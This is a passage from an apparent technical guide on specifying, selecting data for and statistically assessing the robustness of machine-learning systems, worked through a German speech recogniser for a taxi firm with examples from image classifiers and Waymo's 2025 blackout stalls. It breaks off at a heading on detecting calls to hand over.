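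A full box covers only the attributes in it, so someone who sings a taxi order in German would fall in the same cell as someone who speaks it. The catalogue partly allows for this. If the categories can't be complete, or if the detector has to work on inputs that nobody listed, developers should also test it on other OOD datasets, preferably from a related use. They can create more OOD data by splitting their own. For example, the company could remove all southern German speech, retrain the recogniser on the rest, and check whether the detector flags southern speakers as unfamiliar.

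Every kind of input on the list also needs a planned response, such as handing the decision to a person. Poretschkin and colleagues warn that even a closed setting can produce unexpected inputs, such as a person on a conveyor belt. They set no general threshold for completeness, so much depends on the assessor. A written argument for completeness is still useful because an outsider can check it for missing kinds of input.

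### Turning "poor audio" into a criterion

A good criterion should pass four tests, and "poor audio" fails all of them.

*Two people should apply it alike.* The company can check this by asking two engineers to sort the same 200 recordings. Suppose each labels 50 of them "poor audio" and they agree on 160 recordings, or 80 per cent. Some of that agreement is luck. If they had labelled at random in the same proportions, they would have agreed on 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 62.5 per cent. A common statistic, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

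$\kappa = \dfrac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \dfrac{0.80 - 0.625}{1 - 0.625} \approx 0.47$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If a rewritten rule raises agreement to 196 of 200 with the same proportions, kappa is about 0.95.

*Testers should be able to apply a criterion without looking at the system's output.* The criterion "recordings that the recogniser can't understand" guarantees a bad score for any recogniser. "Recordings on which its confidence is below 50 per cent" is little better because, as Poretschkin and colleagues note, neural networks often report high confidence in badly wrong answers. Selecting cases by how events turned out can also distort a comparison, a problem familiar from weather forecasting.

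*The criterion should have levels of severity.* Suppose the recogniser gets 86 per cent of words right at 0 to under 5 dB and 66 per cent below 0 dB. The overall score is 80 per cent if 70 per cent of the noisy test recordings are at the milder level, and 76 per cent if each level has the same number of recordings. A customer near a building site needs to see the 66 per cent score. With separate levels, the company can also set a different target for each, which the Fraunhofer catalogue allows.

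*The company should set its criterion for noisy speech before testing.* After seeing the recogniser score 80 per cent on speech under 5 dB, a drop of 14 points, the company could redefine noisy speech as anything under 10 dB. If speech at 5 to under 10 dB scores 90 per cent and is equally common in the test set, the combined score is 85 per cent and the drop shrinks to 9 points. The company may improve the criterion after a test, but should then give the criterion a new version number and test on new recordings.

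"Poor audio" probably meant several things at once, including noise, echo and dropouts, and each needs its own rule. The one for noise could read:

> **Noisy speech, version 1.** A ten-second clip meets this criterion if the signal-to-noise ratio is below 5 dB during at least one full second of speech. The clip is Level 1 if its lowest one-second value is from 0 to under 5 dB, and Level 2 if that value is under 0 dB. Testers measure the ratio with the software version named in the test plan, before they run the recogniser. Both levels are outside version 1 of the intended domain, so the test measures OOD robustness.

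The clip with the lorry's horn meets the one-second rule. The fixed clip length matters because longer recordings have more chances to meet the rule. If each second had an independent 1 per cent chance of being noisy enough, a five-second recording would qualify about 5 per cent of the time and a one-minute recording about 45 per cent. The domain description has to use the same measure of noise as the criterion. Otherwise the clip with the horn would be inside the domain according to its average of 5.1 dB but outside it according to the criterion. Level 2 clips may be scarce, so testers will probably have to add noise to quieter ones.

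### When many inputs are atypical at once

A criterion written for single inputs can miss a failure that occurs only when many inputs arrive at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Waymo already had a procedure for dark lights. According to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo's driverless cars treat them as four-way stops but sometimes request a confirmation check before crossing. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage also caused a spike in these requests, and the backlog led to delays that added to the congestion. Waymo says the same procedure had worked in smaller outages.

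Suppose, using invented numbers, that staff can answer 10 requests per minute. A local outage that produces 2 requests per minute causes no lasting queue. If a city-wide outage produces 15 per minute, the queue grows by 5 every minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait 30 minutes. This delay can occur even if every car handles its own junction exactly as it did in testing.

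Besides the traffic jams, an ambulance lost 40 minutes and people had to retrieve Waymo cars manually at least 63 times, according to the county transport authority, SFCTA. SFCTA also reports that more than 1,500 of the cars stalled, but that figure may count some cars more than once. The data Waymo gave its state regulator list 1,593 stoppages, according to The Voice of San Francisco, and a car can stop repeatedly. Each stoppage lasted at least two minutes, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*.

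Waymo's explanation is plausible, but the company has the most at stake, and it gives no figures for the number of requests or the length of the delays. Some cars may have stopped only because the traffic around them had. Even so, the account suggests that testing the whole service takes more than a criterion like "a traffic light is dark", which describes what one car meets. The test also needs something like "at least 500 lights are dark at the same time", and it needs to include the staff who answer requests.

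Waymo responded bottom-up, with an update that gives its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively, which should help in the next power cut. On 4 July 2026, heavy traffic after a fireworks display stranded dozens of its cars in San Francisco's Presidio district, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). The two events may have had different causes, but in both, many cars had the same problem at once.

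The speech company faces a smaller version of this problem if its recogniser hands Turkish calls to a person. Testing with one Turkish call an hour checks whether the recogniser detects them. If a football match brings thousands of Turkish fans to Salzburg, the taxi firm also needs to know what happens when 40 such calls arrive in ten minutes and only two people are on duty to answer them.

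## Selecting data that match the specification

The speech company now has an alternate domain to test, Austrian German, and a criterion, speech below 5 decibels. These need different kinds of data. ISO's draft distinguishes three types of dataset:

- A *common dataset* is one set of examples representative of a domain. Testers typically apply automatic transformations to it as part of the test.
- *Paired data* contain a normal and an abnormal version of each example, which differ only in the condition tested. The draft's term is "instance-level contrastive data".
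- *Two-set data* ("set-level contrastive data") consist of one dataset from normal conditions and one from abnormal conditions, with no matching of single examples. The two can differ in size and source, but the condition tested must be the main difference between them.

In paired and two-set data, the normal examples must represent the intended domain.

The draft also lists four ways to acquire data: selecting existing examples, generating new ones, transforming existing ones, and searching a collection for *minimal pairs*, which are two examples that differ in only one respect. True minimal pairs are rare in existing speech collections. A Swiss German test set described in *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* comes close, with 3,515 sentences recorded in each of seven dialect regions. But a different person speaks each version, so the voice changes along with the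 dialect.

A named alternate domain usually leads to two-set data. For example, Austrians and Germans are different people, so an Austrian recording has no exact German counterpart. A criterion leads to paired data if testers can impose the condition on recordings they already have.

| Specification | Usual data | How to acquire them | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austrian German | Two-set | Select or record Austrian speech | Transcripts of both sets |
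| Speech under 5 dB | Paired, or a common dataset plus added noise | Transform recordings from Germany | One transcript per pair, or none if testers only compare outputs |
| Whispering callers | Paired, approximately | Record the same people speaking normally and whispering | One transcript per pair |
| Turkish calls, to test detection | Two-set | Select Turkish recordings | Only "inside" or "outside" the domain |

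### When testers need transcripts

To measure a performance drop, testers need a correct transcript of every recording. They can reuse the original transcript for a noisy copy because the speaker's words haven't changed. *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2023) notes that testers generally make this assumption about perturbed inputs. The assumption fails when noise drowns out a word, so the company should ask people to transcribe a sample of the noisy copies. *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports such a check on a test set of real speech, much of it artificially distorted. Human listeners had an average error rate of 4.7 per cent, so most of the speech was still intelligible.

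If the specification requires only that the output stay the same, testers can compare the outputs with and without noise and need no transcripts. However, this comparison does not measure the loss of accuracy. Suppose that in every 100 words, noise turns 15 right words into wrong ones, corrects 1 wrong word and replaces another wrong word with a different wrong one. Testers will count 17 changes, although the share of correct words has fallen by only 14 points, from 94 to 80 per cent. The comparison also misses the 4 words that were wrong in the same way both times, so a recogniser that sends a taxi to the same wrong street with and without noise would count as stable.

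No such comparison is possible for the Austrian recordings, since they have no German counterparts, so the company has to pay for transcripts.

### Making the Austrian and German recordings comparable

Suppose the company buys a collection of Austrian phone calls and compares it with its German test set. The two sets may also differ in microphones, topics and transcribers, and each of these differences can change the score.

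In the German set, 10 per cent of recordings are landline calls. The recogniser gets 85 per cent of words right on those and 95 per cent on the rest, which gives the usual overall score of 94 per cent. In the Austrian set, 60 per cent of recordings are landline calls, and the recogniser gets 79 per cent of words right on those and 89 per cent on the rest.

| Share of landline calls in the Austrian set | Austrian score | Drop from 94% |
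|---|---|---|
| 60%, as bought | 0.6 × 79 + 0.4 × 89 = 83% | 11 points |
| 10%, matched to the German set | 0.1 × 79 + 0.9 × 89 = 88% | 6 points |

Nearly half of the original drop came from the telephones. Testers can match the data by discarding surplus landline calls or giving them less weight. But they can only match attributes that somebody wrote down, and each additional attribute they match leaves fewer comparable recordings.

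Matching isn't always the right choice. If 60 per cent of the Salzburg taxi firm's callers use landlines, 83 per cent is the better forecast for the firm, while the matched figure is a better measure of how Austrian German affects the recogniser.

The more thorough solution is to record both groups under one protocol, with the same phones, tasks and transcription guide. The Bavarian radio recordings that Blaschke and colleagues used come fairly close to this. The dialect and Standard German stories were different, but they came from one broadcaster and shared a genre and style. Different microphones or topics are therefore unlikely to explain much of the gap between the error rates, which were 31 per cent for dialect and 9 per cent for Standard German.

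Speaking style needs particular care. *Using Kaldi for Automatic Speech Recognition of Conversational Austrian German* reports a best error rate of 0.4 per cent for speakers from Graz reading aloud and 48.5 per cent for the same group chatting with people they knew well. The gap overstates the effect of style, because the researchers used different systems for the two tasks and built the language model for read speech partly from the test sentences. Still, a company that compared Germans reading aloud with Austrians chatting would learn almost nothing about how Austrian German affects its system, because the speaking style would differ too.

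A strict protocol can make speech unnatural. For the main Swiss German datasets, researchers showed people Standard German sentences to say in dialect. This supplied a transcript for every recording, but speakers tended to keep the word order and vocabulary of Standard German. The company could instead give Germans and Austrians the same task, such as ordering a taxi from the station to a given address, and let them choose their own words.

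Image datasets have the same problem. ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, tests whether a classifier copes with a change of style, but the shapes and viewpoints change too. *CNS-Bench* (2025) reduces the problem by generating images in which the style changes gradually and the layout varies less.

### Adding noise to the same recording

With noise, testers can avoid most of this work, because adding it to a recording from Germany changes nothing else. If the speech has average power $P_x$ and the noise $P_n$, testers reach a signal-to-noise ratio of $r$ decibels by multiplying the noise waveform by

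$a = \sqrt{\dfrac{P_x}{P_n \cdot 10^{r/10}}}$

before adding it. If speech and noise have equal power, $a = 1$ gives 0 dB and $a = 0.56$ gives 5 dB. One recording can therefore supply a pair at every level of severity in the criterion.

*NOPE-HYPE* (2026) compares recognisers trained on speech with different kinds of added noise. Random "Gaussian" noise, which sounds like hiss, was a poor substitute for noise from real environments, while noise from a more detailed simulator worked about as well as real noise. These results concern training data, but they are a good reason not to test a taxi firm's recogniser on hiss alone.

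Adding real traffic noise to calm speech doesn't fully reproduce a call from a busy road, because people there raise their voices and speak differently. The company can check how much this matters by comparing artificial mixtures with real noisy calls. CHiME-4, a speech dataset described in *Denoising GER* (2025), suits this check because it includes both real recordings from buses, cafés, pedestrian areas and street junctions and clean speech mixed with noise from the same four settings.

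### Collecting rare cases

Testers can't convincingly add some conditions to an existing recording. Turning a calm caller into a crying one is an example. Suppose 1 in 2,000 recordings has a crying caller. To find $k$ examples of something that occurs with probability $p$, the company needs on average

$N = \dfrac{k}{p} = \dfrac{100}{1/2000} = 200{,}000$

recordings for 100 examples. At ten seconds each, that is about 556 hours of listening, for a sample that is still fairly small.

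Software can screen the recordings first. If a detector finds 90 of the 100 crying callers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other recordings, people need to listen to about 2,090 recordings instead of 200,000. The 10 callers it misses may be the ones who sound least like typical crying, in which case the test set will contain too many obvious cases.

Buying a ready-made collection may not help, because the people who compile collections often remove unusual recordings. The data pipeline for *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* rejected more than 15,000 clips with a signal-to-noise ratio under 10 dB, so the remaining data contain no speech under 5 dB. The researchers in Graz left out one person with an unusually halting reading style, which is sensible for studying typical speech but unhelpful for testing robustness.

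The company could also collect rare cases deliberately, by paying 20 actors to order taxis while crying. It would have 100 recordings within days, but acted crying may differ from real crying. The proportion of crying callers in this test set also wouldn't reflect how often they call, so the company would have to estimate that from its logs.

### Synthetic speech

Text-to-speech software is even cheaper and can produce any sentence in any number of voices. In *Synthetic Twins*, Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues (2026) measured how much synthetic recordings are worth. They made an artificial copy of each of 507 recordings of people reading Turkish sentences aloud, then ran speech recognisers on both sets. They defined the worth of a synthetic test set as the number of randomly chosen real recordings that would estimate the true error rate equally well.

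Copies in one program's standard voices were worth 9 real recordings, and the recognisers' error rate was 5.7 points lower on them than on the real speech. Tuncer and colleagues then changed one feature at a time. Giving the copies the originals' background noise, frequency balance and compression made them worth 45 real recordings. Cloning each speaker's voice mainly helped to reproduce which sentences were hard to recognise. The best copies, which combined a second program's clones with the original recording conditions, were worth 122 real recordings in tests with six recognisers and 70 with nineteen. Matching the speaking rate as well made the first program's copies much too hard to recognise, possibly because its speed control damaged the speech.

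Synthetic speech is an especially risky substitute for recordings of unusual speakers. Tay and colleagues found that the recogniser Whisper Large V3 had an error rate of 3.7 per cent on synthetic English child speech and 21.7 per cent on real children. The synthetic voices had roughly the right pitch but lacked children's hesitations and unsteady articulation. *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026) reports a similar gap for a recogniser trained on synthetic speech, with error rates of 2.1 per cent on synthetic voices and 16.4 per cent on real ones. But in *A Text-to-Speech Pipeline, Evaluation Methodology, and Initial Fine-Tuning Results* (2022), an older program's child voices were harder to recognise than real ones, with error rates of 25.6 per cent and 15.3 per cent respectively. Since synthetic speech can make the error rate look either too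 low or too high, the company can't correct for it by adding a fixed margin.

Tuncer and colleagues recommend keeping a small set of real recordings, cloning those speakers' voices, and adding the real recording conditions only if the synthetic speech is still too easy. Anyone reporting a result from synthetic speech should also report how many real recordings it is equivalent to.

### Whether artificial changes stand in for natural ones

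Much robustness research assumes that a system that copes with artificial changes will also cope with natural ones. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known test of this assumption. It evaluated 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions, including blur, noise, simulated weather, deliberately misleading alterations and new collections of unaltered photographs.

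Taori and colleagues took each classifier's score on the new images and subtracted the score that its accuracy on ordinary images would predict. They called the difference *effective robustness*. If classifiers that score 80 per cent on ordinary images usually score 68 per cent on the new ones, one of them that scores 71 per cent has an effective robustness of 3 points. Boglioni and colleagues later did the same in a study of language models.

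Robustness to artificial alterations barely predicted effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected to reproduce the original test set. When robustness was averaged over many alterations, the correlation was 0.24 for corruptions such as blur and noise, and −0.05 for alterations designed to mislead the model. Some individual alterations, such as changes in brightness, were better predictors, but none was reliable across all the natural shifts.

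Recent work mostly supports this caution, though with less data. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) compares training methods for vision transformers, a current type of image model. The methods' ranking under natural shifts didn't hold under artificial corruptions, although two of them had only one run each in the corruption test. *CNS-Bench* shows that rankings can also change with the strength of a corruption, so averaging over all strengths hides differences between models.

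Other results suggest that artificial data may be good enough for choosing between systems that differ widely, even if it gives the wrong error rate for each. In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026), models that made more errors on generated images also tended to make more on real ones, even though a neural network could easily tell real photographs from the output of four modern image generators. Tuncer and colleagues likewise conclude that synthetic speech supports coarse comparisons between speech recognisers.

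The effect of an artificial change also depends on the original recordings. Tay and colleagues inserted short bursts of noise between stretches of English speech and averaged the word error rates of seven recognisers. The rate rose from 4.1 to 6.7 per cent on read sentences, but from 19.9 to 87.6 per cent on conversations. Simulated landline sound added 6.3 percentage points to the error rate for read speech and only 0.6 for conversation. If the company tested noise on people reading aloud, it would greatly underestimate how many more errors noise causes when its callers speak.

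The company's paired noise test still supports the claim that added traffic noise lowers the score by 14 points. To make a claim about roadside calls, the company should also test some real ones. Iyer, Wang and Koyejo (2026) did this for *SCENEBench*, a test of how well AI models understand audio. They made clips artificially, for example by laying everyday sounds over speech, and checked the test against 20 natural clips per task. If the score on real calls is close to 80 per cent at a similar noise level, the cheaper artificial pairs are probably adequate for routine testing.

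### Faults to look for in the data

**Overlap with the training data.** ISO wants test sets to be independent of the training data in meaning, as far as is reasonably practical, so removing exact duplicates isn't enough. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* reports that training Whisper on the test recordings themselves cut its measured error rate from 25.7 to 13.9 per cent, whereas training it on 1,367 hours of other Swiss speech left the rate almost unchanged, at 25.6.

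Overlap between the training and test data can make a system look either more or less robust. If some of the Austrian test recordings were in the training data and the Austrian score rose from 88 to 93 per cent, the drop from the German score would shrink from 6 points to 1. If some of the German test recordings were in the training data instead and the German score rose from 94 to 97 per cent, the drop would grow to 9 points. An assessor therefore has to check both sets. With paired data, the clean originals must also stay out of training, because a recogniser that has learned a sentence may fill in words that the noise hides.

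Some recognisers have adapted to a public test set in subtler ways. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026) examined VoxPopuli, a set of European Parliament speeches whose official transcripts contain many mistakes, often leaving out an audible "thank you" before "Mr President", for example. The six recognisers with the best scores reproduced 18 to 30 per cent of these mistakes, and the others at most 10 per cent. Many reproduced fewer of them when a generic synthetic voice or a clone of a new speaker from June 2026 read the same words. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), by some of the same researchers, found at least one sign of such adaptation in most of the recognisers tested.

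In the widely used version of VoxPopuli, 40 per cent of the test speakers also appear in the training portion. Lebryk and colleagues found that recognisers copied mistakes no more often for those speakers than for the others, so removing the shared speakers would not have solved the problem. Recordings of new speakers made after training ended are safer, and they may be the only safe choice if a supplier won't disclose its training data.

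Transcripts may follow a different convention from the one specified. Blaschke and colleagues transcribed the same dialect recordings in both dialect spelling and Standard German, and the two versions differed by 57 per cent at word level. Even within Standard German, about 11 of the 25.6 points of error in the Swiss study came from valid wording that differed from the official transcript.

Counting valid alternatives as errors distorts a performance drop when it affects one set more than the other. Suppose a speech recogniser has a measured error rate of 12 per cent on Austrian speech and 6 per cent on German speech, but 4 of the Austrian points and 1 of the German points are valid alternatives, such as *Januar* where the transcriber wrote *Jänner*. The real error rates are then 8 and 5 per cent, and the drop is 3 points instead of 6. An assessor can check for this by having one person re-transcribe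 50 recordings from each set without seeing the recogniser's output.

Some test sets are filtered by what a system gets wrong. ImageNet-A, for example, contains only photographs that one classifier, ResNet-50, had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that less accurate classifiers scored close to chance on it. Among more accurate ones, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ordinary images came with at least 8 extra points on ImageNet-A. That rapid improvement reflects the choice of images that ResNet-50 got wrong, and is weak evidence about robustness in general.

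The company would create the same illusion by testing its next version on 100 calls that the current one failed. Suppose both versions fail on 5 per cent of all calls, but the new one fails on only 60 of those 100. The current version scores 0 per cent on this test set and the new one scores 40 per cent, although neither is better overall. As with the echoing calls, the test set should include calls that the current version handled correctly as well as those it failed. ISO's draft requires organisations to document and justify their selection criteria, so an assessor can check them for such filtering.

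## Selecting the assessment method and the threshold

After choosing its recordings, the company has to decide what to calculate from them and which result will count as a pass. ISO's draft describes performance drops as especially useful for assessing OOD robustness. For in-domain robustness, it describes targeted tests, which count how often a known perturbation makes the output wrong, as especially useful. It also covers methods that estimate the probability of a failure. Whichever of these methods it uses, the company must set a threshold before running the test. If it plans to hand difficult calls to a person, it can test OOD detection instead.

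### Performance drops

A taxi firm cares less about single words than about whether the car goes to the right address, so the company now counts an utterance as wrong if the recogniser gets the order wrong. Suppose this happens with 8 per cent of 2,000 German utterances and 13 per cent of 1,000 Austrian ones. The performance drop is 5 points, but a different sample of callers would have given a slightly different figure. With error rates $e_G$ and $e_A$ and sample sizes $n_G$ and $n_A$, the company can calculate a 95 per cent interval:

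$(e_A - e_G) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\dfrac{e_G(1-e_G)}{n_G} + \dfrac{e_A(1-e_A)}{n_A}} = 5 \pm 2.4 \text{ points}$

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop runs from 2.6 to 7.4 points. If the company repeated the whole test many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true drop.

If the threshold is 6 points, the recogniser passes under ISO's draft, which compares only the measured drop with the threshold. But the true drop could easily be 7 points, which should fail. A recogniser with that true drop would pass a test of this size about 22 per cent of the time.

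A safer rule is to pass the recogniser only if the whole interval lies below the threshold, fail it if the whole interval lies above, and otherwise call the result inconclusive. For an interval centred on 5 points to end at 6, the company would need

$n = \dfrac{1.96^2\,(0.08 \times 0.92 + 0.13 \times 0.87)}{0.01^2} \approx 7{,}200$

utterances in each set. Even then, a recogniser whose true drop is 5 points would have only an even chance of passing, because half of all tests would measure a drop above 5. To give it an 80 per cent chance, the company would need about 14,700 utterances in each set. That is a lot of transcription, so the company should do this calculation before it books any speakers.

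The formula assumes that the utterances are independent. In practice, the company would probably record 20 utterances from each of 50 Austrians, and the recogniser might get most of one person's orders wrong and none of another's. With $m$ utterances per speaker, the margin of error grows by a factor of

$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$

where $\rho$ measures how alike one speaker's results are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results from different speakers, and 1 if they are always the same. If $\rho$ is 0.1 and both sets have 20 utterances per speaker, the factor is 1.7 and the interval widens to between 0.9 and 9.1 points. The 1,000 Austrian utterances then give about as much information as one utterance each from 345 people. Recording 5 utterances from each of 200 Austrians, and from each German speaker too, would cut the factor to 1.2 for the same amount of transcription.

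The company can calculate the interval without knowing $\rho$. It can pick speakers at random from its test sets, allowing repeats, recalculate the drop, and do this several thousand times. The middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval. This technique is called bootstrap resampling. ISO's draft describes a different use of it, in which developers build new training sets and retrain the network on each. That shows how much the network's performance depends on its training data, but doesn't give the margin of error of a test on one finished recogniser.

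The result supports a claim such as "For Austrian callers like those in our sample, the share of orders that go wrong is between 2.6 and 7.4 percentage points higher".

### Targeted tests on paired recordings

With a criterion such as noise, the company can use each recording twice. For example, it could run the recogniser on 1,000 recordings from Germany, then add traffic noise to them and run it again.

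| | Right with noise | Wrong with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Right without noise | 810 | 110 |
| Wrong without noise | 10 | 70 |

The noise turned $b = 110$ orders from right to wrong and $c = 10$ from wrong to right, so the drop is 10 points. Its margin of error is

$\dfrac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \dfrac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = 2.1 \text{ points}$

If the company had used different speakers for the noisy and the quiet recordings, the same error rates of 8 and 18 per cent would have had a margin of error of 2.9 points. To reduce that to 2.1, it would have needed about 2,000 recordings in each set. Pairing helps because a speaker who mumbles does so in both versions, so differences between speakers mostly cancel out.

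For a targeted test, ISO's draft uses the percentage of test cases that fail, which depends on what counts as a failure. If only a right order becoming wrong counts, 110 of the 920 orders that were right at first failed, or 12 per cent. If any change in the order counts, and the noise also turned 30 wrong orders into different wrong ones, 150 of 1,000 failed, or 15 per cent. With a threshold of 13 per cent, the recogniser would pass under the first rule and fail under the second, so the company has to set the rule together with the threshold.

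Paired tests are also useful when the system itself changes. ISO asks organisations to recheck robustness after they move a network to hardware that calculates with different precision, for example from a data centre to a phone. The company can run the same noisy recordings through both versions and count the orders that differ.

A paired result supports a claim about the perturbation used, such as "Adding this traffic noise at 0 to 5 decibels increases the share of orders that go wrong by 8 to 12 percentage points".

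### The probability of a failure

Sometimes the company wants to know about a whole range of perturbations, such as any mixture of engines, horns and voices at any level from 0 to 5 dB. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, treat robustness over such a range as a probability. They argue that most applications have some acceptable level of risk, so it is enough to show that failures are rarer than that. Their method needs three things:

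- the network;
- a function $s(x)$ that is 0 or more when the output for input $x$ breaks a stated rule, and negative otherwise;
- an *input model* $p(x)$, which gives the possible inputs and how likely each one is.

For the recogniser, $s$ could be its score for the best wrong address minus its score for the right one. The probability of failure is then

$P(s(X) \ge 0) = \int \mathbb{1}[s(x) \ge 0]\; p(x)\, dx$

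where the symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 for inputs that break the rule and 0 for the rest.

The simplest way to estimate this is to draw inputs at random from the input model and count failures. If there are none in $n$ trials, the true rate could still be above zero. A failure rate of $p$ would produce no failures with probability $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5 per cent when $p$ is about $3/n$ (the *rule of three*). With no failures in 300 trials, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 1 per cent. A single failure would raise that limit to about 1.6 per cent, and the company would need about 475 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1 per cent. The rule holds only for independent trials drawn from the input model, so 300 utterances by the same three colleagues don't count as 300 trials.

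The same arithmetic works for properties that vary by degree, such as how far the recogniser's confidence falls. After testing 299 random perturbations, an assessor can be 95 per cent confident that the largest fall observed is at least as large as 99 per cent of the falls the input model would produce. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses such tolerance limits to estimate the range of values inside a network, without assuming how those values are distributed. For networks that output numbers, Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, propose a measure that suggests an upper limit on the average squared error under a given perturbation, with high probability. It too needs only the network's inputs and outputs.

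Very rare failures make simple sampling expensive. To show that a rate is below one in a million, the company would need 3 million trials without a failure. Webb and colleagues instead use *multi-level splitting*, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones:

1. Draw 10,000 random inputs and keep the tenth that come closest to failing.
2. Copy these until there are 10,000 again, then change each copy at random, rejecting any change that takes it further from failure than the cut-off in step 1.
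3. Keep the closest tenth again, and repeat until some inputs fail.

Each round multiplies the estimate by about 0.1, so a failure that takes six rounds to reach has a probability of about $0.1^6$, or one in a million.

They tested this on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide, using 500 rules that other researchers had already checked by mathematical proof. Some inputs made the network break 172 of the rules. Splitting found violations of all 172, while simple sampling with 10 billion inputs per rule missed 8. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for simple sampling. The method also worked on an image classifier with about 2 million parameters, but those results were checked only against simple sampling, which can't confirm the rarest probabilities.

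In another experiment, a network for handwritten digits was trained to be robust to changes of up to 0.1 in each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its robustness to changes of 0.2 improved, but its robustness to changes of 0.3 started to fall after about 20 rounds of training. A company that trains its recogniser to cope with noise at 5 dB should therefore test it at 0 dB too, because performance might not improve at both levels.

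Splitting estimates how often a network fails, but does not state the chance of wrongly passing one. *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) adds a limit on that chance. The user picks a critical probability $p_c$ and an error level $\alpha$. The starting assumption is that the network fails more often than $p_c$, and the chance of certifying a network that does is at most $\alpha$. For a $p_c$ of one in 10 billion and an $\alpha$ of 1 per cent, one setting takes at most 64 rounds of about 50 network runs each, or about 3,200 runs in total, whereas simple sampling would need about 46 billion. The guarantee is exact only if each round produces independent samples, which real runs achieve approximately. Tit, Furon and Rousset's later paper, *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, also uses gradients,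 which show how the output responds to small changes in the input.

ISO's draft cites both approaches but again compares only the estimated probability with the threshold. Adopting Tit and colleagues' burden of proof would be better. It works like the rule that the whole interval must lie below the threshold.

A failure probability, even one in 10 billion, depends entirely on the assumed distribution of inputs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, point out that testers rarely know how perturbations are distributed in practice, and that the bell-shaped or uniform noise usually assumed is only illustrative. The paper defines a set of allowed distributions and reports robustness under the least favourable one. Suppose the recogniser fails on 8 per cent of recordings with mild noise and 24 per cent with severe noise. If the two are equally common,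 it fails on 16 per cent overall. If the company knows only that severe noise makes up at most three quarters of cases, it should report 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 24 = 20 per cent. The rate would be higher if the noise could be tailored to each recording, for instance to always cover the street name.

Wang and colleagues prove that their measure lies between robustness under one assumed distribution and robustness to the worst possible perturbation. In tests on image classifiers, it gave lower robustness estimates than commonly assumed distributions did. Their software searches only a limited family of distributions, so it may miss the worst one. The company still has to specify which distributions are allowed.

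These methods are poorly suited to deliberate attacks, as Webb and colleagues acknowledge. An attacker searches for a single input that causes a failure, and random sampling may never find it.

ISO's draft describes two further methods that don't give a pass or fail result. One estimates the smallest perturbation that could change a network's decision, and the other measures how sharply the network's outputs curve as its inputs vary. The draft says to use them only for comparing networks, which seems wise. Webb and colleagues report that an earlier estimate of the smallest harmful perturbation was often provably too large, because smaller perturbations had already changed the decision.

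### The worst shift within stated limits

A similar worst-case search works for changes in the mix of inputs. The company has already calculated what happens if 80 per cent of speakers are men. In reality, age, channel and noise could all shift at once, and some combinations would do more harm than others. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, search for the worst combination within limits that the user sets:

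$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} E_\delta[\ell]$

Here $\delta$ describes how far each proportion moves, $\Delta$ is the set of allowed moves, and $E_\delta[\ell]$ is the average loss (for example, the error rate) after the move.

The method needs only data from the original domain, because it gives more weight to the kinds of input that become more common. Large weights can make the estimate unreliable, as a handful of unusual recordings then decide the result. For small shifts, the researchers use an approximation that avoids the weights:

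$E_\delta[\ell] \approx E[\ell] + \delta^\top g + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$

where $g$ records how fast the loss changes with each proportion and $H$ how that rate itself changes.

They tested it on a model that classified artificial pictures of faces as male or female, with 31 numbers describing how often features such as baldness or lipstick occurred in different groups. Accuracy was 91.2 per cent on the original mix and averaged 87.4 per cent under the worst small shifts that the method found, slightly above the 86.3 per cent it predicted. One typical shift raised the share of older women who were bald from about 5 to 11 per cent, and lowered accuracy more than any of 400 random shifts of the same size. Searching with weights instead found milder shifts, under which accuracy was 88.9 per cent rather than the predicted 82.1.

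When the researchers quadrupled the size limit, the average loss of accuracy rose from 3.8 to 23 points. The limit therefore matters at least as much as the model. In their medical example, a model predicts disease partly from whether a doctor has ordered a laboratory test. With no limit, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones, which is not a useful result. The company should base its limits on evidence, such as the range of ages among people who call its existing customers.

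The shifted mix can contain only kinds of input that occur in the original data. If the German test set has no Austrian speakers, reweighting cannot add them. The method suits the claim "At least 90 per cent of orders will be right for any mix of our existing callers within these limits". Thams and colleagues warn that the result may be far too optimistic if the chosen shifts leave out an important real-world change.

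### Detecting calls to hand over

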